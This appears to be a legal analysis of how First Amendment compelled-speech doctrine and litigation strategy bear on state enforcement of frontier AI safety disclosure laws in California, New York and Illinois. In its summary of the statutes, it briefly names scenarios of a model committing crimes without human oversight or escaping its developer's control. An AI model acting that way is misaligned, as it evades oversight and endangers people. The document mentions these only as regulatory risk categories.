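# First Amendment litigation risk and the enforcement of AI transparency laws by state attorneys general

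## The disclosure laws and the First Amendment tests they may face

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models, which the industry calls "frontier" models, to disclose how they assess and manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Under all three of these frontier AI disclosure laws, the main penalties are sought by the state attorney general, the elected official who sues on the state's behalf. The laws also require companies to speak, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to do that. Companies have already used the First Amendment to block other state disclosure laws, including laws about social media and weedkiller.

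If a state sues a developer under one of these laws, the developer can argue that the law is unconstitutional. If the judge agrees, the state may lose the statute as well as the case. That risk could deter an attorney general from bringing a first case, meaning the first court action to enforce a given statute. Whether it does will depend partly on politics and budgets, but first on how likely a court is to strike down a duty to publish safety information. Judges have three tests for such duties. Few laws pass the strictest test and most disclosure rules pass the most lenient, so the outcome depends heavily on which one the judge chooses.

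### Who the laws cover, and who enforces them

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, set the pattern for these laws. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. The law firm Akerman estimates that the thresholds cover perhaps a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

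The disclosures concern "catastrophic risk", which the statutes define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. In outline, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles these risks, follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell a state office about serious safety incidents.

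The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier version with a law much like California's SB 53. Its fines are far lower than those in the earlier version, which is the one that 2025 articles about the RAISE Act describe.

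Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The bill passed the Illinois House 110-0 and the Senate 52-5, and Akerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout. Their support makes an early challenge from either company less likely, though a company that backed a bill can still challenge the law once the state sues it.

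| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
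| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

As of early December 2026, only California has a frontier AI disclosure law in force, and only its attorney general could bring a first case.

The penalties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to large developers. California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, begins "A large frontier developer". Smaller frontier developers have some of the duties, such as the report with each new model, but do not face these fines for neglecting them. The fines are modest even for large developers: $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any developer above the $500 million line. At the Illinois signing, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough",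 according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

Attorneys general are not the only enforcers, though others have a small role. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a developer that violates their rights. In New York and Illinois, a state agency can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of its ownership and contacts. But if a developer publishes no framework, or publishes a false claim about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general chooses not to sue, none of the three statutes lets a member of the public sue for the penalty. Akerman leaves open whether a private plaintiff in Illinois could cite a violation of SB 315 in a claim under another law, such as a consumer protection statute.

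New York's amendments also include a severability clause, which confines a court's judgment to the part of the law at issue. If a court struck down one duty, the others could remain in force.

### Why an order to publish counts as a regulation of speech

In American law, a rule that makes a company post a document on its website is a rule about speech, because freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, and companies have that freedom as well as people. Lawyers call speech that the government requires "compelled speech".

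The Supreme Court applied the idea to statements of fact in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of their past collections had actually reached charity. The Court struck down the requirement, even though the figure was useful. It reasoned that making people say what they would not otherwise say changes the content of their message, and it held that the First Amendment fully protects charitable appeals.

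Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) argue in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a state that makes a developer publish facts about its models is regulating what the developer says, so a transparency law has to pass First Amendment review. Food labels and securities filings are also compelled speech, but courts mostly leave those requirements in place because commercial speech gets less protection than a charity appeal or a newspaper column. The Supreme Court has also created tests for commercial speech that are easier for disclosure laws to pass.

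### The three tests

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass. Courts apply it to laws that regulate speech by its content, which ordinarily include laws that require someone to say something specific. The state must prove that its law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", the standard the Supreme Court applied in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) when it struck down an Arizona town's rules on outdoor signs. A compelling interest is one of the highest order. Narrow tailoring means, roughly, that the state has no way to reach its goal that burdens speech less. Most laws fail this second requirement, because a lawyer can nearly always think of a less burdensome way.

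The Central Hudson test, which applies to commercial speech, is less demanding. It comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which New York's regulators had banned electric utilities from advertising to promote the use of electricity. Under the test, the First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. To regulate protected commercial speech, the state must show that it has a substantial interest, that the regulation directly advances that interest, and that the regulation is no more extensive than necessary. The Court accepted that New York had a substantial interest in saving energy and that the ban would advance it, but struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for devices that would have saved energy.

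Zauderer review is the most lenient test. It comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which concerned a lawyer's advertisement to women injured by a contraceptive device. The advertisement said that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such advertisements to mention the costs, reasoning that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts about the service. A required disclosure passes if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably relates to a substantial government interest, and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that Zauderer applies.

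If a state ordered an energy drink maker to print "Contains 200 mg of caffeine" on the can, the order would almost certainly stand under Zauderer. Nobody disputes the figure, printing it costs little, and the disclosure plainly relates to public health.

Under Central Hudson, the state needs evidence on whether people who see the figure drink less caffeine and whether a rule for only the strongest drinks would be enough. The label could survive with good studies but could fail if the state has only a hunch.

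Under strict scrutiny, a judge would probably strike down the same label, even after agreeing that health is a compelling interest, because the state could instead publish the caffeine content of every drink on its own website.

### What *NIFLA* did to the word "uncontroversial"

Courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosure rules for businesses without much argument until *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a truthful notice that the state offered free or low-cost family planning services, including abortion. The Supreme Court ruled for the clinics by five votes to four.

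The Court gave two reasons for not applying Zauderer. The notice described services that the state provided, rather than the clinics' own, and one of those services was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". A company facing a disclosure law could now argue that a statement was too controversial for Zauderer to apply, even if it was entirely accurate.

*NIFLA* also covered a separate notice, which required unlicensed centers to state in their advertising that they had no medical license. The Court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied to this notice, because it found that the notice would fail even that test. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and the required text, in as many as 13 languages in some counties, could drown out a center's own message. A disclosure law can therefore also fail because it is "unduly burdensome."

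One passage of *NIFLA* supports the states. The majority wrote that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. It did not explain how to tell when a fact becomes controversial, and lower courts have been working that out since, with inconsistent results.

### Is it commercial speech, and if so, which test?

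In most disclosure cases, a judge has to decide whether the required statement is commercial speech. If it is not, the judge normally applies strict scrutiny and the state will probably lose. If it is, the judge must choose between Zauderer and Central Hudson. Often, the state would probably win under Zauderer, while the outcome under Central Hudson would depend on the evidence.

The core of commercial speech is speech that proposes a commercial transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts also consider whether the speech promotes a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. They disagree about how far the category extends beyond that core, and a safety framework on a corporate website does not closely resemble an advertisement. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that reports on how social media companies moderate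 content were not commercial speech. A state defending SB 53 would want to argue that safety disclosures help customers choose between models. The findings at the start of the statute give that argument only slight support, because they mention consumers and competition once each and focus much more on catastrophic risk and the government's need for timely information.

If the state gets past that point, it faces a disagreement among courts about the role of Zauderer. Many treat it as the ordinary test for compelled commercial speech, whatever the state's interest, and have applied it to cigarette warnings, country-of-origin labels on meat, and a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. Others treat it as an exception to Central Hudson, so a disclosure law that fails Zauderer can still survive under that stricter test. Some avoid the dispute by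 applying Central Hudson first and stopping there if the law survives.

Some judges, and many of the businesses that bring these suits, would limit Zauderer to its original setting, where the state is correcting a misleading advertisement. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position. Defenders of frontier AI disclosure laws should worry about it most, because those laws require reports from developers that have not misled anyone. The position has already had some effect. In March 2026, a federal judge reviewed a California law on AI training data under Central Hudson instead of Zauderer, citing as a reason that the law was far removed from correcting misleading advertising.

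### When scientific disagreement is enough

Abortion is a highly controversial topic. In a series of product-warning cases, courts in the Ninth Circuit considered whether less heated disputes also count as controversial.

Berkeley, California, required cell phone shops to notify customers that carrying a phone in a pants or shirt pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The industry objected that the science did not show phones to be dangerous. In 2019, a year after *NIFLA*, the Ninth Circuit applied *Zauderer* and let the ordinance stand. It acknowledged the disagreement over radiation but found that the notice did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". On that view, scientific disagreement, however extensive, does not make a disclosure controversial.

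Later panels read the word differently. Proposition 65, a California law from 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer. One of them is acrylamide, which forms when foods such as potatoes and coffee beans cook at high heat. The evidence that it causes cancer came largely from animal studies, and scientists disagreed about whether the amounts in food harm people. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction that blocked new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning on food while the case continued. The court cited the scientific debate and the risk that shoppers would take "known to the State of California to cause cancer" to mean that eating the food causes cancer.

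In 2023, the court considered California's warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed. California offered a softer warning that described the disagreement. The court rejected that too under Zauderer, because the warning's underlying message still favored one side of an unresolved question. The warning also failed under Central Hudson, partly because the state could have spread its view of glyphosate through its own advertising or website.

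These rulings can be reconciled. Berkeley's notice reported what a federal guideline said, and nobody doubted that the guideline existed. The Proposition 65 warnings asserted that a chemical was dangerous, which was in dispute. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are drawing roughly this line without stating it, and are more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of those that simply tell users how it works. They add that this is not a formal rule. A state could not count on the next panel to follow it.

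That guess is difficult for AI because researchers disagree more about how likely advanced models are to cause a catastrophe than about the health risks of fried potatoes. Akerman is still fairly optimistic about SB 315. The law's disclosures describe a company's own protocols, its auditors' findings and incidents that have occurred, and the firm observes that no one seems to dispute the importance of having a policy on catastrophic risk. That is a good answer to *NIFLA*, but a weaker one to the glyphosate ruling, where the dispute was over whether the cancer risk existed, not whether cancer matters. The state's better argument is that Proposition 65 made sellers print a conclusion it supplied, while the frontier laws require each developer to publish its own.

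## How the risk of losing could hold back a first case

An attorney general considering a first case faces an uncertain constitutional ruling and could lose more than a win would gain. If California sued a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, and an appeals court held the publication requirement invalid in general, the state could no longer enforce it against anyone.

A loss in California could also threaten the laws in New York and Illinois, which are modeled largely on SB 53. A ruling from a California court or the Ninth Circuit would not bind judges in either state, but developers' lawyers would cite it there, and a US Supreme Court ruling would bind courts in every state. California might also owe the developer's legal fees, and its attorney general would have to explain to voters why a suit to enforce a popular law had led a court to strike it down.

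A win would bring in at most $1 million per violation. On this reasoning, an attorney general is better off leaving the law untested in court, since most developers will obey it anyway.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. The value of a precedent is what the attorney general would pay to get a ruling that upholds the law, or to avoid one that strikes it down. The example assumes that the state can prove the violation, so the only doubt is whether the law survives a First Amendment challenge.

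| Invented input | Ordinary case | Case with strong facts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the statute survives | 60% | 80% |
| Penalty if the state wins | $1 million | $1 million |
| Value of a precedent upholding the law | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of a precedent against the law | $20 million | $10 million |
| State's cost of litigating | $2 million | $2 million |

The expected value of suing is the chance of winning times the value of a win, minus the chance of losing times the cost of a loss, minus the cost of litigating. For the ordinary case, in millions of dollars, that is 0.6 × (1 + 10) − 0.4 × 20 − 2, or −3.4. The state should therefore not sue, even though it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Suing breaks even only when the statute's chance of survival reaches 71 percent, which is (20 + 2) ÷ (1 + 10 + 20).

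The size of the fine has little effect on the break-even point here. Tripling the fine would lower that point only to 67 percent, and abolishing the fine would raise it only to 73 percent. Ten violations at $1 million each, however, would lower it to 55 percent.

Strong facts strengthen the case for suing in two ways. If the developer published a lie about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids, the state would be punishing a false statement instead of forcing the company to speak. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court listed fraud among the few kinds of speech that governments have traditionally been free to restrict. Not every false statement is fraud, but the state would be more likely to win. A loss would also do less damage, because a ruling about false statements would leave the duty to publish in place. With the numbers in the right-hand column, suing is worth $4.8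 million and the break-even point falls to 57 percent.

The result in the ordinary case depends heavily on the assumption that a loss costs twice what a win is worth. If a win were worth $10 million and a loss cost the same, a 60 percent chance of winning would barely justify suing. One reason to expect a loss to matter more is that developers who already obey the law would keep doing so after a ruling that upheld it, while a ruling against it would free them all to stop. But they obey partly because they think the state might sue. If years pass without a case, they may stop expecting one and some may stop complying, which would leave the attorney general with less to lose in court.

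### Companies can sue without waiting

The law is at risk even if the attorney general does nothing, contrary to the example's assumption. A developer can bring a pre-enforcement suit, which asks a court to block a law before the state has used it against that company. X Corp. and the technology trade group NetChoice have both challenged state laws this way.

Federal courts hear only real disputes, so a plaintiff needs "standing", which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. When nobody has enforced a law yet, the injury has to come from the threat of enforcement. The leading case concerned an Ohio law against false statements in political campaigns. As SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* records, the Supreme Court ruled 9-0 in 2014 that the challengers could sue. They had described specific statements they planned to make that the law arguably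 prohibited, and one of them had already faced a complaint.

In *Peace Ranch, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), Judge McKeown, writing for the Ninth Circuit, considered a challenge to a California law that capped rent increases at some mobile-home parks. To challenge a law before it is enforced, a plaintiff must intend to do something that arguably involves a constitutional right, the law must arguably forbid it, and the threat of enforcement must be substantial. The plaintiff does not have to break the law first, as long as it would act differently if the law did not exist.

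The park owner in that case had obeyed the cap. At oral argument, a judge asked the state's lawyer whether she could commit that California would not enforce the law if the owner raised rents by more than five percent, and she answered "No." The court treated that answer, and signs that the legislature had written the law with this park in mind, as proof of a substantial threat. McKeown also quoted an earlier ruling that in First Amendment cases the inquiry "tilts dramatically toward a finding of standing".

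A frontier developer could probably meet this test. It would point to passages in its framework that it publishes only because SB 53 requires them. The lack of any earlier enforcement would not hurt its case much. In *Johnson v. Fliger* (2025), the Ninth Circuit gave little weight to a missing enforcement history because the rules at issue were only months old when the plaintiff sued.

### How a state's silence can weaken a challenge

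An attorney general who says nothing about enforcement gets some protection from legal challenges, and the best example involves a gun law. In 2022, New Jersey passed a law that let only its attorney general sue gun companies whose unreasonable conduct contributed to a public nuisance. Four months later, a trade group challenged the law and won a preliminary injunction. Judge Bibas (2023), in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, threw out the injunction and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case.

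Bibas, writing for the Third Circuit, saw little evidence that enforcement was coming. The state had not used the law against anyone. Only a public official could enforce it, which made a suit less likely than if private parties could sue too. The penalties were civil, so a company that waited to be sued risked money, not prison, and could raise the same constitutional arguments in its defense. The attorney general had said that the law did not apply to lawful commerce, while the trade group had said almost nothing about what its members planned to do.

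The frontier AI disclosure laws also carry civil penalties, which mainly the attorney general can seek, and no state has yet won one. A developer would have one advantage over the gun group, since it could name the exact documents it did not want to publish.

New Jersey then chose when to bring its first cases. On December 12, 2023, less than four months after the dismissal, the attorney general filed complaints against three gun businesses, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Platkin Files Civil Complaints Against Pennsylvania Gun Show Company* (2023). WHYY's *3 gun dealers sued by New Jersey attorney general* (2023) reports that these were the first suits under the law and that the state filed them in its own courts. One accused a dealer of illegally storing guns where people outside the shop could see them, and the others concerned attempts to sell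 untraceable "ghost guns". The state had escaped a general argument about the law and instead brought cases about vivid facts, an approach that was cautious in some ways but still led to enforcement.

Silence about enforcement would probably help California or New York less, because the Third Circuit covers neither. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, calls the credible-threat requirement "quite forgiving" and presumes that the government intends to enforce a law unless it disavows doing so. In *Chiles*, a counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Supreme Court noted that Colorado had defended the law for three years and declined at argument to disavow enforcement against her, and it required nothing more to show a credible threat. The passage is only a footnote on a point Colorado barely contested, but it fits poorly with Bibas's refusal to infer much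 from a state's defense of its own law.

A partial retreat may not end a lawsuit. Idaho's attorney general withdrew an opinion letter about the state's abortion law after physicians sued over it. The Ninth Circuit (2024) let the case continue because the attorney general had not disavowed the letter's interpretation and remained free to enforce it. A full disavowal does work, and the Second Circuit ended a challenge to a New York City law on lease guaranties after the city unequivocally gave up any intent to enforce it against the plaintiffs. But an attorney general who promised not to enforce SB 53 would give up the enforcement power that caution was supposed to protect.

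Restraint by an attorney general could still work by leaving developers with no reason to sue. A lawsuit against a safety law is bad publicity. A company that already publishes a framework might never challenge the duty to publish one, but it would fight hard once the state demanded a penalty.

In the invented example, assume a developer's suit would also cost the state $2 million to defend and leave the law the same 60 percent chance of being upheld, but with no fine to collect. Such a suit would be worth −$4 million to the state, slightly worse than the −$3.4 million from suing first. The attorney general therefore loses less by going first if the chance of a developer's suit is above 85 percent. At 20 percent, waiting is clearly better.

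### Suing first to get a state court

Filing first can also keep the dispute out of federal court. Under the doctrine of Younger abstention, from *Younger v. Harris* (1971), federal judges usually refuse to interfere with an enforcement case already under way in state court. The Supreme Court created the rule for criminal prosecutions and later extended it to some civil cases.

In *Yelp Inc. v. Paxton*, Judge Bress (2025) listed the requirements for a federal court to abstain in favor of a state civil case. The state case must be ongoing, concern an important state interest, and allow the defendant to raise federal objections. It must also either resemble a criminal prosecution, as suits for civil penalties often do, or involve the state's interest in enforcing its courts' orders. Finally, the federal suit must have the practical effect of stopping the state case.

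Yelp, the review website, had put notices on the pages of crisis pregnancy centers warning that they typically offered limited medical services. In September 2023, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, told Yelp that he intended to sue it for deceptive trade practices. Five days later, Yelp sued him in federal court in California, alleging retaliation for its views on abortion. Paxton sued Yelp in a Texas court the next day. Although Yelp had filed first, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the federal case had to yield to the Texas case, because the federal court had done nothing substantial on the merits before Texas filed.

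There is an exception for suits that a state brings in bad faith, but Bress described it as narrow. A suit's lack of merit must be "so palpable and overwhelming as to fairly demonstrate bad faith", because otherwise every defendant in state court could ask a federal judge to intervene.

The First Amendment does not create an exception of its own. Hawaii sued drug companies in state court over allegedly deceptive marketing, and the companies argued that federal judges should look harder at a case involving speech. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Bristol-Myers Squibb Company v. Clare Connors*, holding that the type of case mattered, not its particular facts. The companies told the Supreme Court that eight other appeals courts do examine the particular facts, but the justices declined to hear the case in June 2021, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Bristol-Myers Squibb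 Co. v. Connors*. New York and Illinois may therefore have somewhat less certainty than California.

An SB 53 suit for penalties looks like the kind of case the Ninth Circuit had in mind. If California filed one in state court, the developer could not ordinarily move it to federal court just by raising a First Amendment defense. It would have to argue that defense through California's courts before asking the US Supreme Court for review. California judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit even on federal questions, so they could disagree with its 2024 decision that social media companies' content-moderation reports were not commercial speech. Even if they did not, the state would have chosen the court, the defendant and the facts.

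*Younger* abstention usually stops only the company that the state has sued, so another developer or a trade group could still go to federal court. Abstention also doesn't apply if a developer wins a preliminary injunction before the state files its case. The developer's main difficulty would be challenging the whole statute, which became harder after *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

The calculation depends on which court hears the case. Suppose the law's hypothetical 60 percent chance of surviving applies only in state court, and it has a 50 percent chance if a developer sues in federal court. The developer's suit would then be worth −$7 million to the state, and suing first would make sense for the state if its chance of being sued were at least about 49 percent.

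### A subpoena can now start the fight

Attorneys general often investigate before they sue, and a recent Supreme Court ruling makes that stage riskier for them. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and does not provide or refer for abortions. The subpoena demanded information including donors' names, phone numbers, addresses and places of employment. First Choice sued in federal court, but the lower courts dismissed the case because no state court had yet ordered the group to hand anything over.

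The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on April 29, 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the justices found that a demand for private donor information discourages people from associating with a group as soon as the state makes it. The attorney general's later promise to keep the names private did not undo the injury. Americans United for Life, an advocacy group that welcomed the ruling, quotes the Court in its *First Choice Decision Analysis* (2026) as saying that a party "need not always wait for the government to take coercive action" before suing.

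The Court decided only that First Choice had standing, not that the subpoena was unconstitutional. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) tells companies that the decision gives them more leverage to narrow a state's demands and stronger grounds for going to federal court. It also warns that the ruling rests on the right of association and does not open every subpoena to challenge.

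A frontier developer has customers and investors rather than donors, and a request for its safety test results would not obviously discourage anyone from associating with it. The developer would need a different argument, perhaps that the request interferes with its decisions about what to publish. Even a doubtful argument could let it reach federal court while the state was still gathering evidence and had not filed a case. An attorney general can avoid some of this risk by starting with violations that are visible without a subpoena, such as a developer's failure to publish a framework.

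### Who pays the lawyers

In American courts, each side normally pays its own lawyers. One exception is section 1988 of title 42 of the US Code, which lets the "prevailing party" in a civil rights suit recover a reasonable fee (Law360, *Is The 'Prevailing Party' Over For Civil Rights Attys?*). Companies that challenge state laws under the First Amendment usually sue under a civil rights statute, section 1983, which means they can claim fees if they win. California agreed to pay X Corp.'s fees when the two settled their dispute.

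The risk of having to pay a developer's attorney's fees is a weak reason for an attorney general not to sue. A developer that only defends itself against a state's penalty suit has not brought a civil rights claim, so section 1988 would not ordinarily entitle it to fees. The risk comes mainly from suits that companies start, and a state faces it whether or not it enforces the law.

The Supreme Court has also reduced the risk. Virginia used to suspend the licenses of drivers who had not paid court fines. Drivers sued and won a preliminary injunction. The legislature repealed the law before trial, so the parties agreed to end the case. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Court denied the drivers attorney's fees because a preliminary injunction is based on a prediction about who will win, and no court had conclusively resolved their claims. A Harvard Law Review comment, also titled *Lackey v.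 Stinnie*, notes that the appeals courts had unanimously taken the opposite view.

After *Lackey*, a state that loses an early round can repeal or amend its law and owe no attorney's fees under section 1988, if that ends the case before a lasting ruling on the merits. The decision may discourage small civil rights practices from taking cases. One lawyer told Law360 about now having to calculate how to "keep the lights on". *Lackey* makes a state's early losses cheaper, but it does little to keep frontier developers out of court, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can pay its own lawyers.

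### What one would see if the brake were real

The absence of cases is weak evidence that fear of losing is holding states back. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, most of the few companies it covers may be complying, and the attorney general's staff may have more urgent work. Fear that a court would strike down the statute would affect which cases states bring, which laws they cite, and when they act.

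| What happens | If litigation risk holds states back | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A developer plainly breaks a disclosure duty | The state does nothing, or settles for a warning letter | The state sues, or explains its restraint by the facts or a lack of staff |
| The same conduct breaks a disclosure law and an older general law | The state cites only the older law | The state cites both |
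| A state chooses its first case | It picks a false statement over a failure to publish, even if the failure is more serious | It picks the most serious violation |
| An appeals court rules on a similar law | Suits increase after a state win and stop after a loss | The number of suits follows incidents, complaints and budgets |
| A developer challenges the law in federal court | The state hurries to file its own case in state court, since waiting no longer protects the law | The state's plans for enforcement do not change |
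| Fines reach $3 million in New York and Illinois | Those states sue about as rarely as California | They sue more often, if low fines were the obstacle |

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI may fit the middle column, since its caption cites older general laws. But an attorney general can also have ordinary reasons to use an older law, such as larger penalties, familiar precedents or conduct that took place before the new law took effect. The choice would be much better evidence of caution if the complaint described a clear violation of SB 53 and still omitted the statute.

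## X Corp. v. Bonta: California's content-moderation reports

California has already lost part of Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587), a disclosure law passed in 2022 to make social media companies explain how they police users' posts. X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, challenged the law in September 2023, almost four months before the first reports were due. The attorney general had not enforced it against the company. A developer challenging SB 53 would almost certainly cite the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in the case, which dealt with the content-moderation reports.

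### What companies had to report

AB 587 required social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue to post their terms of service, including how users could flag content and what the companies might do about it. They also had to file a report with the attorney general twice a year, for publication in a searchable online archive. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2022) records that lawmakers had amended the bill to cut the reports from four a year to two and drop a requirement to disclose training materials.

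The dispute was mostly about the reports. A company had to state whether its terms of service defined each of five kinds of content: racism or hate speech, radicalization or extremism, misinformation or disinformation, harassment, and foreign interference in politics. The report had to include any such definitions. Lawmakers later added a sixth kind, the distribution of controlled substances.

The company also had to describe any policies meant to address those categories and give statistics on them, including how many items it had flagged, how many it had acted on, how often users had viewed and shared those items, and how often users had appealed and won. It had to break these figures down, for instance by whether a person or software had flagged the item. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, counted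 161 separate disclosures in the original version.

The law did not require a company to ban hate speech, or even to define it. A company without a policy could report that it had none. But a company that failed to file a report, or left out or misstated something important, faced a civil penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost about $5.5 million, more than five times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53.

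### X sued before the state could enforce the reporting duty

X filed its complaint on September 8, 2023. The first reports were not due until January 1, 2024 (FindLaw, *California Code, Business and Professions Code*), so X could not yet have broken the reporting duty when it sued. The *Answering Brief* that Attorney General Rob Bonta and his staff filed in the Ninth Circuit in March 2024 stated that he "has not investigated or charged X Corp." under AB 587 and that X had faced no genuine threat of imminent prosecution (Bonta, Patterson and colleagues, 2024).

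The nearest thing to a threat of a lawsuit was a letter that Bonta sent to X and four other large social media companies in November 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. In it, he expressed concern about election disinformation and mentioned the new law only once, in a footnote about the additional transparency obligations platforms would have in 2024. X still cited Bonta's public statements as evidence that the law would push companies to change what they removed.

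The lack of enforcement did little to protect the law. X claimed that a federal statute on platforms' liability overrode AB 587, and Bonta argued that this claim was premature because the state had taken no action. He did not make that argument against X's First Amendment claim, which the Ninth Circuit decided without discussing whether the state had threatened anyone.

The filing deadline probably explains why. New Jersey's gun law imposed no reporting deadline, so a gun company could wait for the attorney general to accuse it of something. AB 587 required X to write a report by January 1 whatever Bonta did, and X filed one that day while its lawsuit continued. If the injury is having to speak, an attorney general can't prevent it by declining to sue, only by promising to let companies skip the report.

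Other major internet companies apparently planned to comply instead of suing, according to Goldman, but one company's suit was enough to bring the law before a court. For a state deciding whether to wait, the relevant risk is that at least one covered company will sue. That risk can be high even if each company is reluctant. For example, if each of 12 companies independently had a hypothetical 10 percent chance of suing, the chance of at least one suit would be 72 percent.

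Bonta could not have used the reports to start a state court case first, either. By the time they arrived, a federal judge had ruled on X's request for a preliminary injunction, so it was probably too late for *Younger* abstention.

### The trial court treated the reports as facts about a service

Judge William Shubb of the Eastern District of California denied the injunction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on December 28, 2023. He applied *Zauderer*, the lenient test for factual commercial disclosures. He conceded that the reports did not "so easily fit the traditional definition of commercial speech", because they were not advertisements and companies had no particular economic reason to write them. But he followed the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which had applied *Zauderer* to disclosure rules in Texas and Florida social media laws.

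The state then won easily. Shubb found the reports purely factual, because a company only had to identify its existing policies, and uncontroversial, because a report about a controversial subject is not necessarily controversial itself. He accepted that the law seemed to impose "a substantial compliance burden", Courthouse News reported, but did not think the burden was excessive under the First Amendment. He also found that the state had a substantial interest in helping people decide where to get and share news.

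### How the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result

A unanimous three-judge panel reversed Shubb on September 4, 2024. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, first concluded that X could challenge the report provisions in general, not only as they applied to X, because every covered company would have to answer the same questions about the same contentious topics, even if only to say that it had chosen not to define them.

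Smith then held that the reports were not commercial speech. They did not propose a transaction. The Ninth Circuit had sometimes treated speech as commercial even without such a proposal, including targeted sales pitches, contract negotiations and warnings about products in shops. But he thought all of these gave customers the terms of an actual or potential deal, whereas the reports expressed an opinion about such terms by revealing "whether a company believes certain categories should be defined and proscribed".

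The Supreme Court's factors for close cases, from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), supported the same conclusion. The reports were not advertisements, and he saw no economic motive for their content.

California had called AB 587 a pure transparency measure. Smith asked, "transparency into what?" A report might reveal whether a company thought that slogans from campus protests were hate speech, or that posts about election fraud were misinformation. Smith reasoned that writing those beliefs into a moderation policy did not make them commercial. If it did, almost any disclosure about a company's activities would get the weaker protection, and a state could make a social media company publish its managers' political affiliations because some customers might care about them.

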